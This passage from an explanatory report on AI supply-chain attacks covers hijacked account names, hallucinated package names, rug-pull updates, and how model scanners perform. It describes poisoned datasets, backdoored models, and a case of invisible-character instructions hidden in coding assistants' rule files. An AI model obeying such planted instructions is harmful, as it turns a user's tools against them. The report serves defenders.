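Account age is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 3,501 Spaces belonged to 175 Hugging Face accounts, most of them created in 2025, and JFrog thinks the attackers hijacked some of these. A rule that blocked new accounts would have missed them, although it would have caught the GitHub accounts.

The same Hugging Face accounts held another 201 model repositories, some containing the game-cheat pages and others empty. The attackers could presumably have filled them with hostile models instead, using the stars to make the linked GitHub projects look popular, but the campaign doesn't show that they planned to.

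### Names whose owners have gone

An attacker can take over a trusted name, instead of imitating it, once its owner has given it up. When a publisher deletes or renames an account, old tutorials and programs still use the old address. If the registry lets someone else register the old name, the attacker can upload a model at that address, and software that requests the old model will receive the new one.

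Unit 42 (2025) tested the reuse of account names on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse*. A deleted account's name could become available for anyone to register. When a publisher transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. But if the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, requests to the old address can go to the stranger's model instead.

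Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models in the cloud, both listed models whose original publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models that opened a remote connection, and deployed them from the services' catalogues. In each case they gained access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models by names vulnerable to this attack.

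The researchers attacked only environments they had set up, but their demonstration shows that a customer could choose a model from a large company's catalogue and receive a stranger's files. The customer would see no misspelled name or unfamiliar website.

In response, Google scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and marks them so that customers can't deploy them. This protects customers who choose from the catalogue, but not developers whose programs still contain the old name.

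To prevent the same problem, GitHub permanently retires a repository's name if people cloned the project more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. This protects popular projects, but not a dataset that only a few companies use. Researchers have also found ways around the rule.

The strongest evidence that a stranger who takes over a package's name also gets its users comes from PyPI, the registry for Python packages. JFrog estimated in *Revival Hijack* (2024) that somebody could take over the names of 22,000 deleted packages. The company registered many of the more popular names itself and published empty packages under them, which recorded nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads, but a hostile package can compromise an automated build too. JFrog also found a real attack, in which a new owner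 took over the name pingdomv3 after the original developer deleted the package, then added hostile code.

### Names that language models invent

Developers often ask a language model which package to install. The model predicts a likely name instead of looking one up, so it sometimes suggests a plausible package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers that name so that developers who follow the suggestion can end up installing the attacker's package.

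ATLAS divides the attack into two techniques. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062), the attacker questions a model and notes which of its recommendations don't exist. In Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060), which is the staging step, the attacker registers one of those names, which may also be a web address or a company name.

The empty `huggingface-cli` package, which had 30,000 downloads, shows how such a name can arise. The real `huggingface-cli` command came in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado (2024) ran the test for Lasso Security, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, and found the invented name in the installation instructions of an Alibaba research project. Once a wrong name is in documentation, people can install it without asking a language model.

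*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the largest study of package names that models invent. It collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models and checked every package the models recommended against the registries.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Packages recommended | 2.23 million |
| Recommendations that didn't exist | 440,445 (19.7%) |
| Different invented names | 205,474 |
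| Average rate for commercial models | 5.2% |
| Average rate for open models | 21.7% |

For an attacker, whether a model repeats an invented name matters more than how often it invents names overall. A name that a model produces only once is useless because no later user will receive it. Researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names a model reliably repeats by running the same prompt several times.

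Comparing these names with common misspellings wouldn't catch most of them, because only about 13% were within one or two characters of a real package's name.

Lanyado's tests gave higher rates, with at least one invented package in about 24% of GPT-4's answers and 65% of Gemini's. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from Spracklen and colleagues, who asked different questions and counted individual recommendations, several of which may appear in one answer.

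All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody should apply their rates to the leading models of late 2026. Later tests suggest that the problem has changed more than it has disappeared:

- Twist and colleagues (2025), in *Library Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested six newer models with the kinds of request that developers make. A one-letter misspelling in the request led to an invented library in up to 26% of tasks, and asking for a recent library did so in up to 84%. These are the worst results for any model, not averages.
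- Park (2025) of Trend Micro, in *Slopsquatting*, compared coding agents with plain language models on 100 web-development tasks. Agents that reasoned through the task and checked their work invented about half as many packages, but didn't stop completely.
- Sonatype (2026), in *State of the Software Supply Chain*, asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for nearly 37,000 software components. About 28% of its answers named a version that didn't exist. An attacker can't usually exploit this, because only a package's owner can publish new versions of it.

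A modern agent can search a registry before it installs anything, which prevents a failed installation when nobody has registered the package name. The search offers little protection once an attacker has registered the name, because the agent will find a package there, perhaps with a convincing description.

Invented package names can also outlast the models that produced them. In January 2026, Eriksen of Aikido Security described the npm package name react-codeshift in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and first appeared in a set of skills that a language model had written. Developers copied the skills, and the name spread to 237 repositories. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could. Releasing a better model wouldn't have removed the name from those repositories, and agents that followed the skills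 would still have tried to run the package.

Researchers registered both huggingface-cli and react-codeshift, so neither case shows that criminals have made money from an invented name.

### Honest versions followed by a hostile update

In a rug pull, the user chooses a harmless version of a component, and the publisher later replaces it with a hostile one. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* points out that people often check a component most carefully when they first consider using it. A developer who spends an afternoon reviewing version 1.0 may let a build script install version 1.1 without looking at it.

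The hostile updates to postmark-mcp and the Mir2k models each came within two weeks of the first upload. These cases are therefore better evidence that updates escape scrutiny than that criminals are as patient as MITRE describes.

An attacker can skip the wait by taking over a project that people already trust. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. For the first two, they tampered with the package's automated build process, so the malware didn't appear in the source code on GitHub. TrojanPony exploited the same kind of trust on a smaller scale, as 20 of the affected repositories belonged to legitimate developers whom the attackers had compromised.

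In a takeover, the publisher's history, stars and downloads are all genuine, so checking the publisher's reputation would make the user more confident in the hostile update. Pinning an earlier version keeps the update out only if the artifact doesn't fetch anything else when it runs.

The fake Privacy Filter's loader fetched its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the malware did without altering the repository. The malware in the game-cheat campaign JFrog reported looked up its control server's address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, and the attackers had changed that record 14 times. Two downloads of either program would have been identical even if the attacker had changed the command or server address between them.

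## Finding and refusing staged artifacts

A staged artifact is usually public before anyone uses it, so a defender may be able to find it and have it removed before it does harm. Other steps of an attack rarely offer that chance. The attacker writes the malware on a private computer, and by the time a victim has run it, the victim's passwords may already have been stolen.

This argument holds only if the artifact is public, somebody checks it and can recognise it as hostile, and the registry removes it before people use it.

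### Testing the case for early removal

Most staged artifacts are public because attackers need strangers to find and download them. But the hostile part may be stored elsewhere or hidden. The fake Privacy Filter's script fetched its command from a text-sharing site, and a web page can show its hidden instruction only to AI agents. An attacker who overwrites an image in Pellworth's own registry publishes nothing, so only Pellworth can notice the change.

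Some kinds of artifact are easier to recognise as hostile than others. An analyst can read a script or a chat template, and there are few innocent reasons for a model to connect to an unknown server when it loads. Analysts mostly can't recognise backdoored weights or poisoned dataset rows as hostile. A false sentence about dog food, for example, looks much like a true one.

People and programs look for staged artifacts, but they miss some. In March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that none of the site's scanners had flagged it three days later. They found it with ModelShield, their system for running models and watching what they do. Another independent researcher, Düzgün, found the "uncensored" models in November.

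The last assumption, that removal comes before use, is the weakest. The table gives the times for four hostile models on Hugging Face in 2026. The first three come from Ali and Case.

| Model | Time since upload | Recorded downloads |
|---|---|---|
| A fake Qwen2 model that gave an outsider control of the computer | Detected after three days; Hugging Face then removed it within two days | 108 at detection |
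| A fake MiniLM model that started other programs when it loaded | Detected within an hour | 126 at detection |
| A fake Llama model that stole login details and opened a remote connection | Detected after three hours | Not given |
| Mir2k's first "uncensored" model | Disabled within about six days | 1,488 after about five days |

Even an hour was too slow to prevent downloads. But most models on the site never reach 200 downloads, so 126 in an hour for an unknown model suggests that many were made by programs, possibly including other people's scanners.

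The table includes only models that people caught, so it can't show how long a typical hostile artifact lasts. Some last much longer, such as the phishing pages that stayed on Hugging Face Spaces for more than a year.

Removal also leaves existing copies in place, such as the timdedid model in Ollama's library. In its entry on agent tools with hostile code (T0110.001), MITRE warns that an installed copy can keep misbehaving after the registry removes the original. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily clean a model either. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models derived from the flagged text classifier inherited its risky file format.

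Early removal therefore protects mainly people who haven't downloaded the artifact yet, so Pellworth could use only models that have been public for at least a month. That rule would have excluded all four models in the table. Waiting works only if other people check the models in the meantime, and it doesn't help against a backdoor that nobody knows how to detect.

### What registries scan for

Hugging Face runs three kinds of scan of its own, according to Digregorio and colleagues. The first uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to check every uploaded file for known malware. The second uses PickleScan to list the functions a pickle file would call and mark the suspicious ones. The third looks for passwords and access keys that publishers uploaded by accident, which protects publishers more than the people who download their models.

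The site also shows results from two outside companies. One of them, Protect AI, sorts its findings into code that runs when a model loads, code that runs when someone uses the model, and backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues describe the backdoor category as covering hidden changes to a model's architecture, so a clean result is little evidence that the weights are safe.

Other registries do less or disclose less. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, doesn't publicly document any scanning of users' models for malware or unsafe pickle files. It relies mainly on running models in its own isolated online notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads a model and loads it on their own computer. PyTorch Hub has no central store to scan, because the models stay in their publishers' GitHub repositories. The PyTorch team maintains a list of models, and publishers submit a pull request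 to join it.

Registries don't necessarily remove the models that a scanner flags, so developers could still use thousands of the models that Protect AI had flagged. Removing them all would break a lot of working software. As a result, users see warnings on many harmless models and may learn to ignore the warnings.

### Reading a file or running it

Static inspection means examining a file without loading it as a model. Most static scanners check the functions a file would call against a denylist of dangerous ones. This is quick (PickleScan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model in Ali and Case's tests) and can catch hostile code that would run only in rare circumstances.

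The same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another, so a denylist long enough to catch every attack would also flag many harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool, instead allows only the functions that a particular type of model needs. In the same tests, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 51 of 252 harmless ones.

Attackers can also disguise files so that static scanners miss them. Ali and Case tested four static scanners against 29 disguises that other researchers had published, and none caught all 29.

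Runtime detection means running the model on an isolated machine and recording what happens. Any program uses system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Disguising the model file doesn't change the system calls its code eventually makes.

Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the loading library. An earlier system, which Ali and Case attribute to Casey and colleagues, checked for suspicious calls without identifying their cause, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

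ModelShield tries to solve this problem by connecting each call to its cause:

1. It identifies the model's format and generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a model that classifies pictures.
2. It loads the model and runs it on that input, in a separate process with limits on memory and computing time.
3. It tags every system call with the model operation that led to it. The tag carries over to any other program that the model starts.
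4. It compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns of attack. Reading a password file doesn't match a pattern on its own, but reading it and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside server does.

A language model, GPT-5.5, can then search the records of models that passed, looking for harmful behavior that no pattern covers. In a trial on 10,000 such models, it found one malicious file but also raised some false alarms, so a person has to check what it flags.

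### How accurate the scanners were

Ali and Case compared seven tools on the collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, which the makers of PickleBall had assembled.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Static, allowlist | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 |
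| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Runtime | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runtime | 47 | 0 |

Fickling and DynaHug did very badly in this test, probably because neither was well suited to it. Fickling couldn't read the PyTorch files, and the version of DynaHug tested had learned normal behaviour only from text-generating models.

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, or 44%. Ali and Case went through them to find out why.

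| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message | 23 |
| The code needed software that the test machine didn't have | 5 |
| The code worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The code was faulty or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The file was harmless and somebody had mislabelled it | 1 |

They argue that none of these misses was an error of judgement, since ModelShield recognised every attack it observed. Excluding the 28 files that couldn't have done harm, it caught 47 of 56 (84%), and 52 after the researchers installed the missing software. But a registry would have good reason to remove some of those 28 as well, because a publisher who can make a model print a message on a stranger's computer can replace the message with something worse in the next version.

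The count of four files also understates the Windows problem, because ModelShield runs on Linux and both the fake Privacy Filter and Mir2k's trojan targeted Windows. ModelShield would probably have missed both on any system, since loading the model didn't trigger the malware in either case.

Zero false alarms in 252 files doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A scanner that wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless files would still have about a 5% chance of checking 252 of them without a false alarm. On a registry with millions of models, a 1.2% rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

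### The live malware

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all from Hugging Face.

Of those 41, ModelAudit caught 93%, Fickling 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. ModelShield scores 100% on this set because the set consists of the models it found. A fairer check ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together they flagged eight that turned out to be malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and one only read a sensitive file.

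Only two of the 41 count as real-world malware in the paper, which suggests that many of the rest were tests or demonstrations. One was the fake Qwen2 model, which supposedly needed about 300 megabytes of weights but had a weights file of only 10 kilobytes. Anyone who checked the file list could have noticed the mismatch. The other was disguised as a small add-on for fine-tuning. When loaded, it collected details about the computer and its settings and sent them to outside servers.

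Both may have been less serious than they look, since the first came from an account called LQCTestingSpace and the second had "test" in its name, but their code would have worked against a real victim.

The researchers kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. They covered another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including the two they caught within three hours of upload.

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% within 35.5 seconds. One copy could test about 4,850 models a day, so two could keep up with the roughly 6,500 repositories that people create on Hugging Face daily. This estimate excludes download time and files over 5 gigabytes, the researchers' size limit. Existing repositories would need retesting whenever their publishers changed them.

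### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when hostile artifacts are rare. Two formulas show how this works:

false flags = harmless repositories × false-alarm rate

share of flags that are correct = hostile repositories flagged ÷ (hostile repositories flagged + false flags)

Düzgün found five hostile repositories among about 3.27 million. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 3,270 false flags, and only one flag in 655 would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 14 weeks to check them all.

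| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | About 182,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | About 3,270 | 0.15% |
| 0.001% | About 33 | 13% |

The 5.6% comes from a test in which Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them. A manual check confirmed eight as malicious, so the other 557 flags were false. Any single scanner would have raised fewer false alarms, but it might also have missed some of the eight.

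A registry can reduce the work by running only the models that a static scanner has flagged. One copy of ModelShield would take nearly two years to test 3.27 million models, but about five weeks to test 182,000. But any malicious model that the static scanner missed would skip this second test.

Pellworth can act on weaker evidence than a registry can. If its engineer is choosing between three similar models and a scanner flags one, she can pick another, even though the flag is probably wrong. A registry that removed models on the same evidence would punish thousands of honest publishers.

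### Why five is a minimum

Düzgün found the five in a single search that covered only chat templates and GGUF files, so it would have missed a hostile pickle file or Python script. The search also couldn't include anything Hugging Face had already removed.

Other searches of the same site found far more malicious models. Ali and Case's two scans found a total of 146 in under five months. If the rate in their first scan, 41 in 105,000, held across all 3.27 million repositories, there would be nearly 1,280. About 28% of the alarms from the scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would then be correct, instead of 0.15%.

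That estimate is also rough, because it comes from six weeks of new uploads and includes harmless demonstrations. The true number is unknown, so any figure quoted for a scanner's reliability depends on a guess about it.

### Seven checks for Pellworth

Pellworth's engineer has only one model, one dataset and one base image to check, so she can spend more time on each than a registry can. The table lists her checks in order, starting with those she can do without opening anything.

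| Check | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | Imitations of a known name, whatever they contain | Hostile material from the real account |
| Pin by hash | Later changes to a model, dataset, image or tool | An artifact that was already hostile; changes to web pages |
| Verify the signature | Files that somebody altered after signing | A hostile file that the publisher signed |
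| Prefer formats without code | Hostile code inside the model file | Backdoored weights, poisoned rows, hostile chat templates, separate scripts |
| Open it in isolation | Damage from code that runs during the test | Backdoors, poisoned rows, code that stays inactive during the test |
| Record where it came from | Nothing directly, but it speeds up the response to a warning | All hostile material, until someone identifies it |
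| Watch for later changes | Continued use after someone exposes the artifact | Anything that nobody has exposed |

She should confirm the publisher by following the registry link on the publisher's own website, instead of trusting a search result or the trending list. That would have kept her away from the fake Privacy Filter. She should also check whether the dataset is a copy of an older one and, if so, compare the two.

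Next she edits the build script to pin the model and dataset by their full commit hashes and the base image by its digest. If the model's configuration refers to a second repository, she has to pin that too. She should run the remaining checks on the pinned versions, or she may ship a file she hasn't checked.

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key. The publisher uses the key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the file afterwards, the check fails. MITRE's entry on code signing describes this as a guarantee that nobody has manipulated a model since its publisher signed it.

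A valid signature proves where a file came from, but it doesn't prove that the publisher meant well. Mir2k could have put valid signatures on its trojans. A signature can also be valid on a file that an honest publisher never meant to release. In the Ultralytics attack, the intruders tampered with the automated build process, so a signature added at the end of that process would have covered their malware. The engineer also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the repository she is checking, because an imitator can supply a key along with the model.

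Choosing a weights-only format removes one place for code to hide, provided that the loading library uses that copy of the weights.

She then opens the model on a machine with no access keys, client records or network connection. She should also ask the model some questions, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did nothing hostile until ModelShield ran them on an input. An attempt to connect to an outside server is an easy warning sign to look for, although some legitimate software also tries to download files or check for updates. The test machine should use the same operating system as the computers that will run the model.

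An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a system. Pellworth's would include the model, the dataset, the base image and the software libraries, with the source, hash and download date of each. It should also name the models that the base model came from. Hugging Face has a tag for this, which Nguyen and colleagues used to trace how flagged models spread. But publishers fill in the tag themselves, so a dishonest publisher can omit or falsify it. Research by Huang and colleagues, cited in the same study, found that developers often leave such dependencies unstated and track them poorly.

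Suppose a researcher exposes the dataset as poisoned six months after Pellworth's product goes on sale. The engineer can check the list and find out in minutes which versions of the product used the dataset, rather than possibly having to work out from old scripts what she downloaded. MITRE also recommends that developers sign these lists so that an intruder can't edit one undetected.

The last check continues for as long as Pellworth uses the artifact. The engineer should treat every update as a new artifact and repeat the checks before changing the pinned version. She should also look at the original repository from time to time, because Pellworth's own copy will keep working after a takedown and nothing in the product will alert her. If the registry has removed the repository or its scan results have changed, she needs to find out why.

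None of this helps much with the web pages the assistant reads. For those, the company has to rely on limiting what the assistant can do.

MITRE suggests testing such defences by sending a controlled, untrusted model or dataset through the company's normal process for acquiring one. Pellworth could ask a colleague to propose a harmless model from a lookalike account and see whether anyone objects. This would show whether people follow the checks on a busy day.

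### The mitigations in ATLAS

ATLAS lists mitigations, or defensive measures, and links each to the techniques it works against. The 2026.07 release links none to Stage Capabilities (T0079), and PromptRiskDB's copy of the older entry has none either.

Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) has three:

| Mitigation | Kind of artifact | What the registry should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Datasets | Inspect submissions and quarantine poisoned material |
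| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Models | Test submissions for backdoors and unexpected behaviour |
| Vulnerability Scanning (M0016) | Models and agent tools | Scan uploads for malicious code and known weaknesses |

MITRE says that registries should do all three "before listing" an artifact. These measures appear under T0115, so an analyst who files a malicious upload under T0079 instead will find no advice. T0079 probably lists no measures because a victim can't control what strangers upload. But MITRE has now given registries a role in T0115, and the same role would make sense in T0079, which also names model and container registries.

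MITRE links the measures Pellworth could take to steps after staging. It lists signing, comparing hashes and keeping a bill of materials under AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) and User Execution (T0011), which cover the victim acquiring or opening the artifact. It lists records of a dataset's origin under compromised data (T0010.002) and Training Data Poisoning (T0020). MITRE links no mitigation to the rug pull technique (T0109) or to reputation inflation (T0111), although pinning would help with rug pulls.

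### Who should do the checking

Registries are in the best position to stop hostile code because they receive every upload, one check protects everyone, and only they can take the artifact down. Judging by ModelShield's speed, holding a new model until a runtime test finishes would delay most publishers by less than a minute, plus the time to copy the files to the test machine. MITRE's other two measures are much harder because no method reliably finds backdoors in weights, and a registry can't check the facts in a million datasets.

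Publishers can protect their accounts, sign their releases and avoid formats that carry code. These measures make honest publishers harder to imitate or hijack, but they don't stop a dishonest publisher, who controls both the account and the signing key.

Only adopters know what they will use a model for and what it will be able to access, but there's little evidence that they check. In the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined, developers often turned off a safety setting or accepted the loading library's defaults.

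In practice, companies often leave the duty to the user, a pattern Digregorio and colleagues found across both registries and machine-learning frameworks. For example, Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for sharing scikit-learn models, refuses to load object types it doesn't recognise until the user has reviewed and approved them. That's safer than ordinary pickle, but a user who approves everything to get the model working loses the protection.

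According to an ATLAS case study, Pillar Security showed that attackers could use invisible characters to hide instructions in the rule files that coding assistants read. In 2025, Cursor, which makes one of these assistants, decided that the risk was the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning on its site for files that contain hidden text. The warning doesn't remove the file or show whether it's hostile, but it alerts reviewers that there is hidden text to check.

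ATLAS's mitigations for T0115 don't cover what the makers of loading libraries can do. When Hugging Face removed support for dataset loading scripts, it protected every user of the new version, including those who had never heard of the risk. Safer defaults like this are likely to achieve more than advice to developers, because they don't depend on anyone remembering to check.

The clinics can't do most of these checks, since Pellworth chose the parts and packed them into one image. They can confirm that the image comes from Pellworth and pin it. They could also ask for the bill of materials, so that if somebody later exposes the dataset as poisoned, they can check whether they are affected without waiting for Pellworth.
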